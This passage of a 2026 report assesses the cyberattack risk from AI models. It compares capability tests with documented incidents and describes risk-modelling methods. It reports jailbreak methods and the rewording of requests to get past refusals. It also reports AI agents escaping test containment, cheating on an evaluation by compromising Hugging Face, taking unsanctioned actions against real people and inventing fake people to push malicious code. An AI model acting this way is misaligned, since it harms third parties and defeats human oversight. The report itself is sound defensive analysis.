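DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a series of events at which government teams used AI models to search their own published code for flaws. Across nine organisations they made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, about £32 each. Some were critical, and an attacker could have read the same code. But other controls already made some of the flaws harmless, and the cost doesn't include the time staff spent checking what the models reported. The exercise shows that models can cheaply find real weaknesses in real systems, but not how many of those weaknesses would have led to a successful break-in.

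Cloud identity systems, in which an outside provider checks users' logins, are a particular gap in the tests. An intruder who takes over an administrator's cloud account may gain access to many services at once, but a large provider can probably afford better security than most of its customers. No published test shows which effect is stronger.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* provides some evidence about cloud systems in general. Over two weeks, AISI used several models to attack a copy of its research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but held no real data. The agent started with the access of an ordinary researcher and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see. One model found a way to do this by combining five steps, using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine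 review would probably have missed it.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials. AISI's security staff were taking part in the exercise, so it did not test whether a team would have responded in time. The exercise also covered only one platform, belonging to an organisation that employs experts in AI hacking, and AISI gives no count of attempts. Like the first completion of Cooling Tower, the result is useful because it shows that a model can do it at all, which contradicts the assumption that agents would struggle outside simulated office networks.

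### What the attacker must supply

Evaluators switch off safeguards that a criminal using a closed model would have to get around. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards on many different requests. The method worked even against the best-defended systems. Someone who wants only occasional help may not need a jailbreak. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) asked three leading models of the time for help with small technical tasks used in attacks. The models complied with 64% to 81% of requests that revealed a malicious purpose, and with 90% to 99% when the requests were worded neutrally. An agent running a whole intrusion is harder to disguise, because the developer can see every step. Safeguards therefore matter most for autonomous attacks with closed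 models, and very little once an open-weight model can do the same work.

An attacker also needs infrastructure, such as servers, internet addresses that the victim won't block, and a hidden channel for sending commands to the machines it controls. Evaluators give the agent a prepared machine, so the test leaves out the work of setting this up. However, an agent may need less infrastructure than a human intruder. In eight of the ten company experiments by Balassone and colleagues, the attacker used the defender's own tool for managing machines as its command channel.

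Choice of target, by contrast, can make a test understate the threat. AISI gave its agents a single network to attack, whereas many criminals will take any victim that pays. The UK government wrote in an open letter to businesses that "attackers go where defences are weakest". Suppose an agent can break into only 3% of companies, and each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. A gang that tries 1,000 companies will get into about 30, at a cost of $5,600 each. An evaluator who tested the same agent on one typical company would probably record a failure. The 3% is a much better guide to the threat from a spy who wants the files of one particular company.

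Finally, an attacker earns nothing just by controlling a network. A gang that extorts money has to lock or steal files, negotiate, collect payment and launder it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect the technical part to be fairly easy to automate, since a leaked manual from the Conti ransomware gang reduces much of it to installing certain programs and running set commands. None of the tests covers negotiation or laundering. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a hospital can skip both, so the tests resemble sabotage more closely than extortion.

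### Why a score alone cannot show risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at the technology company Cisco, argue from differences like these that a capability test covers only part of a risk assessment. A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur, and estimates its consequences. A capability test identifies the hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but it doesn't help estimate the consequences.

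To complete the estimate of frequency, they propose four factors that influence whether attackers adopt an AI tool:

- **Cost:** whether it makes an existing operation much cheaper
- **Scale:** whether it allows attacks on many victims at once
- **Accessibility:** whether people with little skill can use it
- **Evasion:** whether it gets past existing defences at least as well as current methods

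Once attackers have adopted a tool, the harm also depends on who they are and what they want, whether the tool makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write fluent emails cheaply, in any quantity, for anyone who asks, and fluent emails may get past spam filters. On all four adoption factors, phishing should have surged after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the work of writing emails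 was probably never what limited phishing.

The tests may also have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A model's ability to write convincing emails would be no use to these scammers.

Phishing counts show that a cheap new skill can become available without a visible wave of attacks, but they don't show that attackers ignored it. The number of attacks would stay the same if phishers replaced their human writers with a model, or if better emails deceived more people per attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption may simply be gradual, and their figures end in 2024. Adoption is also hard to measure. The security company Sophos (2026) thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can directly show.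 Sophos sells protection against attacks, but its point is sound, because a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a model typed a command.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also applied their factors to the use of chatbots as hacking assistants. The three models they tested answered between 33% and 55% of 100 technical questions correctly, and they judged the risk moderate because the help saved time but didn't let novices carry out whole attacks. Those models are long obsolete, and the risk is now more worrying because AI systems have improved on all the factors, though only a little on evasion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost less than three hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour. An attacker could run many copies at once, and each would need only a single written objective.

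### Waiting for evidence of use

Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. The objection is stronger when preparation is slow, because evidence that attackers have adopted a capability may arrive too late to prepare for it.

Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace its old records system, attackers start using a new AI capability 12 months after it becomes available, and security agencies take another 6 months to confirm the attacks. If the hospital starts work when the capability appears, the old system is exposed to these attacks for 6 months. If it waits for confirmation, the system is exposed for 24 months, including the 6 months before confirmation and the 18 months of replacement work. Slower adoption by attackers doesn't help a hospital that waits. If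 they took two years to start, the hospital could avoid exposure entirely by preparing early, but waiting for confirmation would still leave it exposed for 24 months.

Early warnings can be false, though. In 2013 researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could make an AI system misidentify it. More than 7,700 later papers cite their work and discuss such images, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda could find no documented case of a criminal using these mathematically designed images to cause harm. People who wanted to fool a camera wore a mask instead. An organisation that had spent heavily on defences against this threat would have neglected more urgent ones because, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue, limited budgets force everyone to set priorities.

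Each side is right about different measures. The hospital should replace its records system on capability evidence alone, since the work is slow and would protect it against human attackers too. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) similarly advises that effective security controls remain the best defence as models discover more flaws. An expensive product that defends only against AI agents is harder to justify without evidence that attackers are using such agents, or at least an argument about which obstacle the agents remove.

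### Which costly step AI makes cheap

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a method for making that argument. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. From these and from records of past breaches, they chose seven types of attack to represent the whole:

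- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a website
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page

They then divided each type into stages, from researching the victim to achieving the attacker's goal, and looked for bottlenecks, which are stages that take attackers a lot of time, effort or expertise. They identified these from breach records and experts' estimates of how demanding each stage is relative to the others. Evaluators can then test whether a model makes a bottleneck easier to get through, and security teams can see which defences will soon become less effective.

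How much time a model saves an attacker depends on which stage of the attack it speeds up. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 80 to find and exploit a flaw and 5 to write emails. A model that does all the email writing reduces the total to 95 hours, while one that cuts the 80 hours to 8 reduces it to 28. In the second case, the other 20 hours make up 71% of the total, up from 20%, so they become the bottleneck and the best place for defenders to cause delay.

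The method depends heavily on its inputs. Much of the record of AI misuse came from known state-backed groups using Gemini, which Google could monitor. The record therefore provides little evidence about anyone who preferred an open-weight model, and it counts attempts, many of which may have achieved nothing. The seven types of attack also overlap, since a ransomware attack often begins with phishing. The researchers acknowledge that cost estimates are subjective and depend on context.

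In their now-dated tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, with a limit of 30 commands on each, and the researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. It succeeded on 40% of tasks in operational security, which includes avoiding discovery, but on only about 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges came from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. In Irregular's evaluation of Astra, the order was reversed, with 100% for exploitation and 52% for evasion. The two sets of challenges differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that exploitation is no longer the bottleneck it was in early 2025. For many attackers, the hard part will now be staying undetected and turning access into something valuable.

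### When a test understates the danger

Readers who know how tests overstate an agent's ability can easily go too far and dismiss the results. In April AISI warned that its ranges were easier targets than real environments. That warning was reasonable for ranges with hardly any defences, but it doesn't apply to Zero Energy. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's Peter Haigh noted after the December result that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

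According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the NCSC considers fixing known flaws and controlling access more important for most organisations than worrying about unknown flaws. Many organisations still have work to do on these basics. An agent attacking one of them may not need original research like Astra's on Zero Energy, because a default password may be enough, as it was in many of the experiments with AI defenders.

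Attackers can also put more resources into an attack than evaluators put into a test, which is partly why AISI treats the Zero Energy result as a lower bound. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, and even ten times that would be very little for a gang that expects a large ransom.

AISI's cloud exercise gives some idea of what a human helper adds. The method that took the least effort to set up, having a model review the platform's source code, produced many alarming reports of flaws that turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Two other methods took more human effort and gave more conclusive results. In one, AISI built a dedicated autonomous agent. In the other, a security researcher steered a model and followed up its best leads by hand. Both found the five-step route. The exercise did not measure how much faster the researcher was, or whether a less skilled person would have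 helped at all.

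## Comparing test results with attacks that have happened

Real attacks can check a test result in a way that another test can't, because evaluators choose the network an agent attacks and where it starts. In a real attack, somebody had a reason to break in, and the victim had its usual defences. If agents can cross weakly defended networks in tests, and investigators then find agents doing the same in real companies, it matters much less how lifelike the test was.

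A confirmed intrusion shows that an attack is possible but seldom how often such attacks succeed, because investigators rarely know how many organisations the attackers targeted. Investigators also often don't know which model the attackers used or how much they helped it.

### Four things to establish about an incident

News reports call very different events "AI attacks". To compare them with test results, a reader needs to know whether the attackers used AI, whether AI carried out most of the attack, whether it acted without human direction, and whether the attack caused harm.

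An investigator needs separate evidence to show that an attack used AI, that AI did most of the work, that nobody was directing the agent, and that the attack caused harm. A script that still contains a chatbot's explanatory comments is good evidence of AI use. Showing that AI did most of the work requires a record of the commands and of who or what issued them. To show that nobody was directing the agent, the record must also cover the moments when a person could have approved or stopped a step. Evidence of harm usually comes from the victim. Harm doesn't depend on how automated the attack was. A gang that uses AI only to translate its ransom notes can close a hospital, while a fully autonomous agent may fail to break into anything.

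| Case | AI used | AI did most of the work | No human direction | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, November 2025 | Yes | Probably | No | A handful of intrusions, damage unknown |
| Zero-day campaign that Google reported, May 2026 | Very likely | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Attacks with the ARTEX tool, from August 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Not shown for a whole attack | Large thefts of personal data |
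| Exploit-writing agent that Google reported, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, for one stage | Yes, for one stage | Stolen data, but the agent's part is unclear |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Compromised systems |
| AISI's test agents on the internet, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found |

In the two July cases, evaluators gave the agents a goal, but nobody told them to attack a real organisation.

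### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

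Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work independently. It based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not explain what it was counting. In one of its two worked examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. The AI's share of the working time in these examples was between 86% and 99%. Its share of the commands was probably higher, because Claude sent several requests a second at its peak. Its share of the decisions was much lower, because people chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take.

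AI therefore probably did most of the work, but humans directed it. Others can easily miss this distinction when they repeat the figure. For example, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that agents performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign". This claim is broader than Anthropic's, because a campaign includes choosing the victims.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other companies could have looked for in their own records. Anthropic also didn't name the victims, whom it had an obvious reason to protect. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the attribution to China, the number of intrusions or the automation figure, and later reports that repeat the figure add no evidence for it. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the campaign a notable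 development but says its actual impact is unknown. Anthropic admitted in its report that spies had misused its product, but it also used the report to recommend AI for cyber defence, which it sells.

Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had no answer key, so they had to check its results themselves. Tests tend not to show this extra work. On Zero Energy, only the correct password hash counted, so a false claim would have scored nothing and misled nobody.

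No model completed The Last Ones unaided until April 2026, but seven months earlier, in the campaign, a model working with occasional human approval had helped to break into several real organisations. Their networks may have been easier to attack than the test range. Even so, a model's failure to finish an attack unaided is weak evidence of what it can do for a skilled group that supervises it.

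### The zero-day campaign that Google reported

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who planned to use a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, against many victims at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

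Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The script contained tutorial-style comments, textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also argued that the flaw was an error in the program's logic, which language models spot better than conventional scanners do, but people find such errors too.

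Google reported no victims and wrote that its discovery of the plan "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the exploit. The campaign might have failed even if Google had not found it. Criminals very likely used AI to develop an exploit for a real product, but the case doesn't show how much of the work AI did.

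### Agentic attack tools in criminal use

In 2026, criminals and spies increasingly used AI tools built for penetration testing. The best known is ARTEX, which its developer published in July. A user gives ARTEX an objective in ordinary language. ARTEX connects to an outside AI model and divides the work among several agents. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, reports that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors.

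Both the use of AI and the harm are well established in the South Korean attacks. Attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* reports that those institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly using the AI hacking tool ARTEX.

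It is less clear how much the agents did alone. The FBI wrote that ARTEX needs little human involvement once a user has set the objective, but this describes the tool's design and doesn't show how often people stepped in during the attacks.

Some of the published numbers also need checking against their sources:

- **ConnectWise customers:** The FBI's alert said that an attack on the software company ConnectWise had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud. In a later FBI statement, which appears in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks*, the wording was "attempted authentication", meaning that the attackers had tried to log in. iAfrica reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised tenants, or about 7% of the total.
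- **Vapor Panda:** According to iAfrica, the security company CrowdStrike found that this Chinese espionage group had targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also cites CrowdStrike but reports about 140 breached targets. If both describe the same campaign, the success rate was either around 5% or nearly 70%, and a reader should consult CrowdStrike before using either figure.
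- **Three hours:** The FBI said that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. This is the time for the fastest cases, not an average.
- **Exposed consoles:** Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this doesn't show how many belonged to criminals.

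The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. The known campaigns don't settle this claim about uplift, because some of the groups behind them already had plenty of expertise.

On 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued its own warning about ARTEX and similar tools. It had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not give a number or identify the federal agencies. CISA said the tools let attackers attack more organisations, faster, but don't change the techniques they use or the flaws they target.

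Google reported on 16 November that attackers had for the first time automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human in the loop. The evidence came from a server that an attacker had left exposed (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). Software on the server examined newly patched web applications, worked out what the patch had fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit. A note on the server called this a "pilot". The server also held stolen data and other attack tools, so a person may have done the rest of the work.

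Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expected attackers to automate whole sophisticated intrusions within three to six months, although the headline mentions only three. Google did not claim that attackers had already done this.

These attacks fit the test results on stealth. Google found that current tools sacrifice stealth for speed, and Irregular saw almost no improvement in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The attacks also show that harm doesn't require the most capable models. Investigators who examined attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX mostly found DeepSeek's Flash models, which the attackers seem to have chosen because they were cheap and capable enough, and had no noticeable safeguards against this use. A security team that waits to prepare until criminals can run a model as capable as Astra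 overestimates how much capability criminals need.

### When agents under test reached real systems

*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the American security company Tenable, lists seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026 in which AI systems carried out attacks or escaped from containment. Counting both kinds of incident together is misleading, because an escape from a test shows what an agent can do on a real network but is not evidence that criminals have such an agent.

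OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cyber evaluation. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews what the two companies disclosed. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses in its public products, and the agents were allowed network access only through an internal service for downloading software packages. They exploited a flaw in that service to get out, collected login credentials and moved from system to system, taking thousands of actions. Siddik used sources up to July 2026 and treats these details as preliminary because they came from the organisations involved and had not been independently confirmed.

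The incident fills a gap that Zero Energy left, because nobody had given the agents a foothold at Hugging Face or designed its systems as a test. It is the best evidence so far that agents can break into a real company from outside without human direction. But one incident isn't enough to tell how often they would succeed, or against what level of security.

Siddik also covers three cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which models reached real organisations' systems from another company's capture-the-flag environment. The models were told in their instructions that they were in an offline simulation, but the environment was connected to the internet. These cases show that the models could attack real systems, but are weaker evidence that they would have done so knowingly.

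AISI's *Incident Report* provides the most complete figures. In July, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

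These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often the models would behave this way. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also misconfigured some of the instructions, which led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going outside its limits. However, some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

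The case also provides rare evidence of agents trying to deceive people. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to argue for accepting it, but the project's maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from the incidents, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Neither July case provides much evidence about criminal use. The evaluators supplied the models, paid for the computing and removed the safeguards. The agents were working to solve a task, not to make money or steal secrets for a government. AISI said the models were not commercially available in the form it had tested, and that it had no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

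### Two claims that misled

In 2025, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management published a working paper with Safe Security, a company that sells cyber risk software. They said that about 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-driven. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. MIT later withdrew the paper.

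The researchers misclassified the attacks. Even good evidence that a gang uses AI would not show that AI drove its attacks. Suppose a gang carries out 100 attacks and uses a chatbot only to translate the ransom note in one of them. A count of attacks by gangs that use AI would include all 100, a count of attacks that used AI would include one, and a count of attacks in which AI did most of the work would include none. Readers who saw only the 80% figure could not tell which of these the researchers had counted.

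In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. It had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Researchers at New York University then identified PromptLock as a prototype they had built for a study, not for crime. Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform* lists the university's article from 28 August, *Large language models can execute complete ransomware attacks autonomously*.

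The prototype showed capability, because its AI model did generate the code for an attack. The mistake was to infer an operational threat from that. Finding a malicious program doesn't show that an attacker made it or that anyone has used it against a victim. ESET had said it had seen no sign of PromptLock in real attacks, but many headlines left this out. Anyone repeating the story could have avoided the mistake by asking who the victims were.

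Overall counts of flaws and exploits can mislead in a similar way. Help Net Security reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the count doesn't show how many of the exploits involved it. Counts of published exploits can also include ones that don't work. After the developers of PHP, a common web programming language, patched two flaws in October, hundreds of nonworking exploits appeared online.

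### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Although the 80% claim failed, there may have been many more cases than the few that are well documented, because victims usually can't tell whether an agent or a person attacked them. Very fast activity can suggest an agent, but an attacker can slow the agent down.

AI developers can see what their customers ask a model to do, which is how Anthropic discovered GTG-1002. But each developer sees only how its own models are used. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers combined OpenAI's models with Claude, so each company's records would have covered only part of the operation. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no record of what they do. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an analysis of the available evidence,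 predicts that more attackers will do this as open models become good enough or safeguards on closed ones become stricter.

Many attacks never become public. The same analysis cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to the police. If investigators could recognise AI's role in a third of the reported cases, and half of those became public, an AI-led attack would have a 2.5% chance of becoming publicly known. These two fractions are invented for illustration. If attackers carried out 40 such attacks in a year, there would be a 36% chance that the public heard of none. With 100 attacks, the chance would still be 8%. A year without public reports would therefore be good evidence that there had not been hundreds of attacks, but poor evidence that there had not been dozens.

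A rise in reports is also hard to interpret, because reports may double without any change in the number of attacks. Google, the FBI and independent researchers have all published ways to recognise ARTEX, so investigators will now find it in attacks that they would previously have attributed to people.

The known cases are probably not typical either. Google found the exploit-writing agent because its operator had left a server exposed. Investigators are also more likely to notice conspicuous agents than stealthy ones, which may partly explain the finding that current tools sacrifice stealth for speed.

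Decoy systems, which imitate real computers to attract attackers, avoid some of these problems because they can record an agent's behaviour whichever model it uses. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's decoys captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. One group was stealing credentials for commercial AI models and using them to pay for the search for more credentials. But Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other systems, and Claude's false claims during the GTG-1002 campaign are a good reason not to accept such claims without verification.

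## Estimating the risk

Known attacks show that AI agents can do real damage, but a company setting its security budget also needs to know how much it stands to lose. One common way to estimate this is to multiply four quantities:

*expected annual loss* = *attackers* × *attempts per attacker per year* × *chance of success* × *loss per success*

The expected loss is the average loss over many years under the same conditions. A capability test mainly helps estimate an attack's chance of success, and usually only part of that chance. The cost of a run also gives a rough idea of how many attempts an attacker could afford.

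### An invented firm

In this invented example, ten gangs each make two serious attempts a year to break into a firm. Each of the 20 attempts has a 2% chance of success, and each success costs the firm £3m. The firm's expected loss is therefore £1.2m a year, although it loses nothing in about two years out of three.

The 2% comes from multiplying the chances of success at several steps. Suppose 10% of attempts get inside the network, half of those take control of it, and 40% of those finish stealing or locking the files before anyone stops them. A result like the one on Zero Energy is evidence about the middle step. An agent that always took control once inside would raise that step from 50% to 100%, and the overall chance from 2% to 4%. Raising the overall chance further would also require getting better at breaking in or avoiding the defenders. The overall chance might stay at 2% if the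 agent were so easy to detect that, after taking control, it finished only half as often.

The firm also expects AI to multiply the number of attempts by between 1.5 and 3, because agents let each gang attack more companies.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 2% | £1.2m |
| AI, both inputs low | 30 | 2% | £1.8m |
| AI, only success high | 30 | 4% | £3.6m |
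| AI, only attempts high | 60 | 2% | £3.6m |
| AI, both inputs high | 60 | 4% | £7.2m |

Each input is uncertain by a factor of two, but the expected loss is uncertain by a factor of four because the errors multiply.

### Replacing invented figures with estimates

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, has developed a method for estimating these quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

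The researchers first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. They narrowed 560 possible combinations to nine by dropping unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking power grids, and favouring attacks that have been common in the past. The nine range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. In the scenario they document most fully, a gang of about ten people with $1m attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. It gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals and encrypts files, and hopes for a ransom of around $100,000.

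They then break each scenario down into the four quantities, and the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting in or moving between machines. The attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one has succeeded, and multiply these chances together.

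The researchers next estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers got no useful help from AI. They draw on past cases and on data from police, government agencies and security companies. For the ransomware gang, the baseline chances are 60% for getting in, 50% for running its own code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for locking the files. Leaving aside steps that nearly always succeed, the gang completes about 11% of its attacks. If AI added ten percentage points to each step, that would rise to about 23%. If AI instead made the 50% step certain to succeed and didn't help with the others, the increase would be almost the same. A model that helps slightly throughout an attack can therefore add as much risk as one that solves a single hard step.

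Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches bad baseline figures by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario before sending it to a reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and spotting planted errors doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

Murray and colleagues link the baseline to AI through two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers rank the tasks in each by difficulty and select five. For each selected task, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate each quantity in the scenario, such as the gang's chance of getting in, if the gang has that model's help. When a new model comes out, an analyst can find the hardest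 task it solves and look up the estimates without consulting the experts again.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate the ransomware scenario's ten uncertain quantities for each of five tasks, which made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates. This process can take up to a month of part-time work per scenario, so the researchers used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

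The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. The computer picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per calculation avoids mixing a pessimist's estimates with an optimist's. After many repetitions, the results show how widely the expected loss could vary given the experts' uncertainty.

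The invented firm can do the same with its two ranges. If every value from 30 to 60 attempts and from 2% to 4% success is equally likely, and the two inputs are independent, the simulated expected losses average £4.05m. Ninety per cent of them fall between about £2.4m and £6.1m. This range is narrower than the table's £1.8m to £7.2m because the inputs are rarely both near their highest or both near their lowest values.

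### What the nine scenarios showed

The estimates suggest that the AI models available in October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's invoice fraud. No single quantity explained most of the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any scenario. The language model's stated reasons for this were that more attempts increase the risk of arrest and need more infrastructure.

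In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The language model's stated rationale was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the model often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare high values that pull an average up. Some of the apparent fall therefore came from how the model expressed uncertainty, and the result is poor evidence that AI made large companies safer.

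The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. The figures are also becoming outdated. The best models of October 2025 solved a little over half of Cybench's tasks and an eighth of BountyBench's, and later models are much more capable. The method needs benchmarks that still contain tasks no model can solve, so it will stop distinguishing between new models unless researchers replace the benchmarks and ask the experts again.

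### Bayesian networks

A risk estimate also has to change when new evidence arrives. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend Bayesian networks for this in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to the ones it influences. Each fact has a probability for each of its possible states, and those probabilities depend on the facts that influence it. When an analyst learns something about one fact, the network recalculates the probabilities of the others.

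The invented firm could use a very small network. Its main uncertainty is whether the gangs have an open-weight model as capable as Astra. If they don't, the firm expects 30 attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, and a loss of £1.8m. If they do, it expects 60 attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, and a loss of £7.2m. The firm thinks there is a 30% chance that they have such a model, so its overall expected loss is 0.3 × £7.2m + 0.7 × £1.8m, or about £3.4m.

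Then a security company reports finding such a model in a real attack. The firm thinks there was a 60% chance of such a report if the gangs have the model, and a 10% chance of a mistaken one if they don't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

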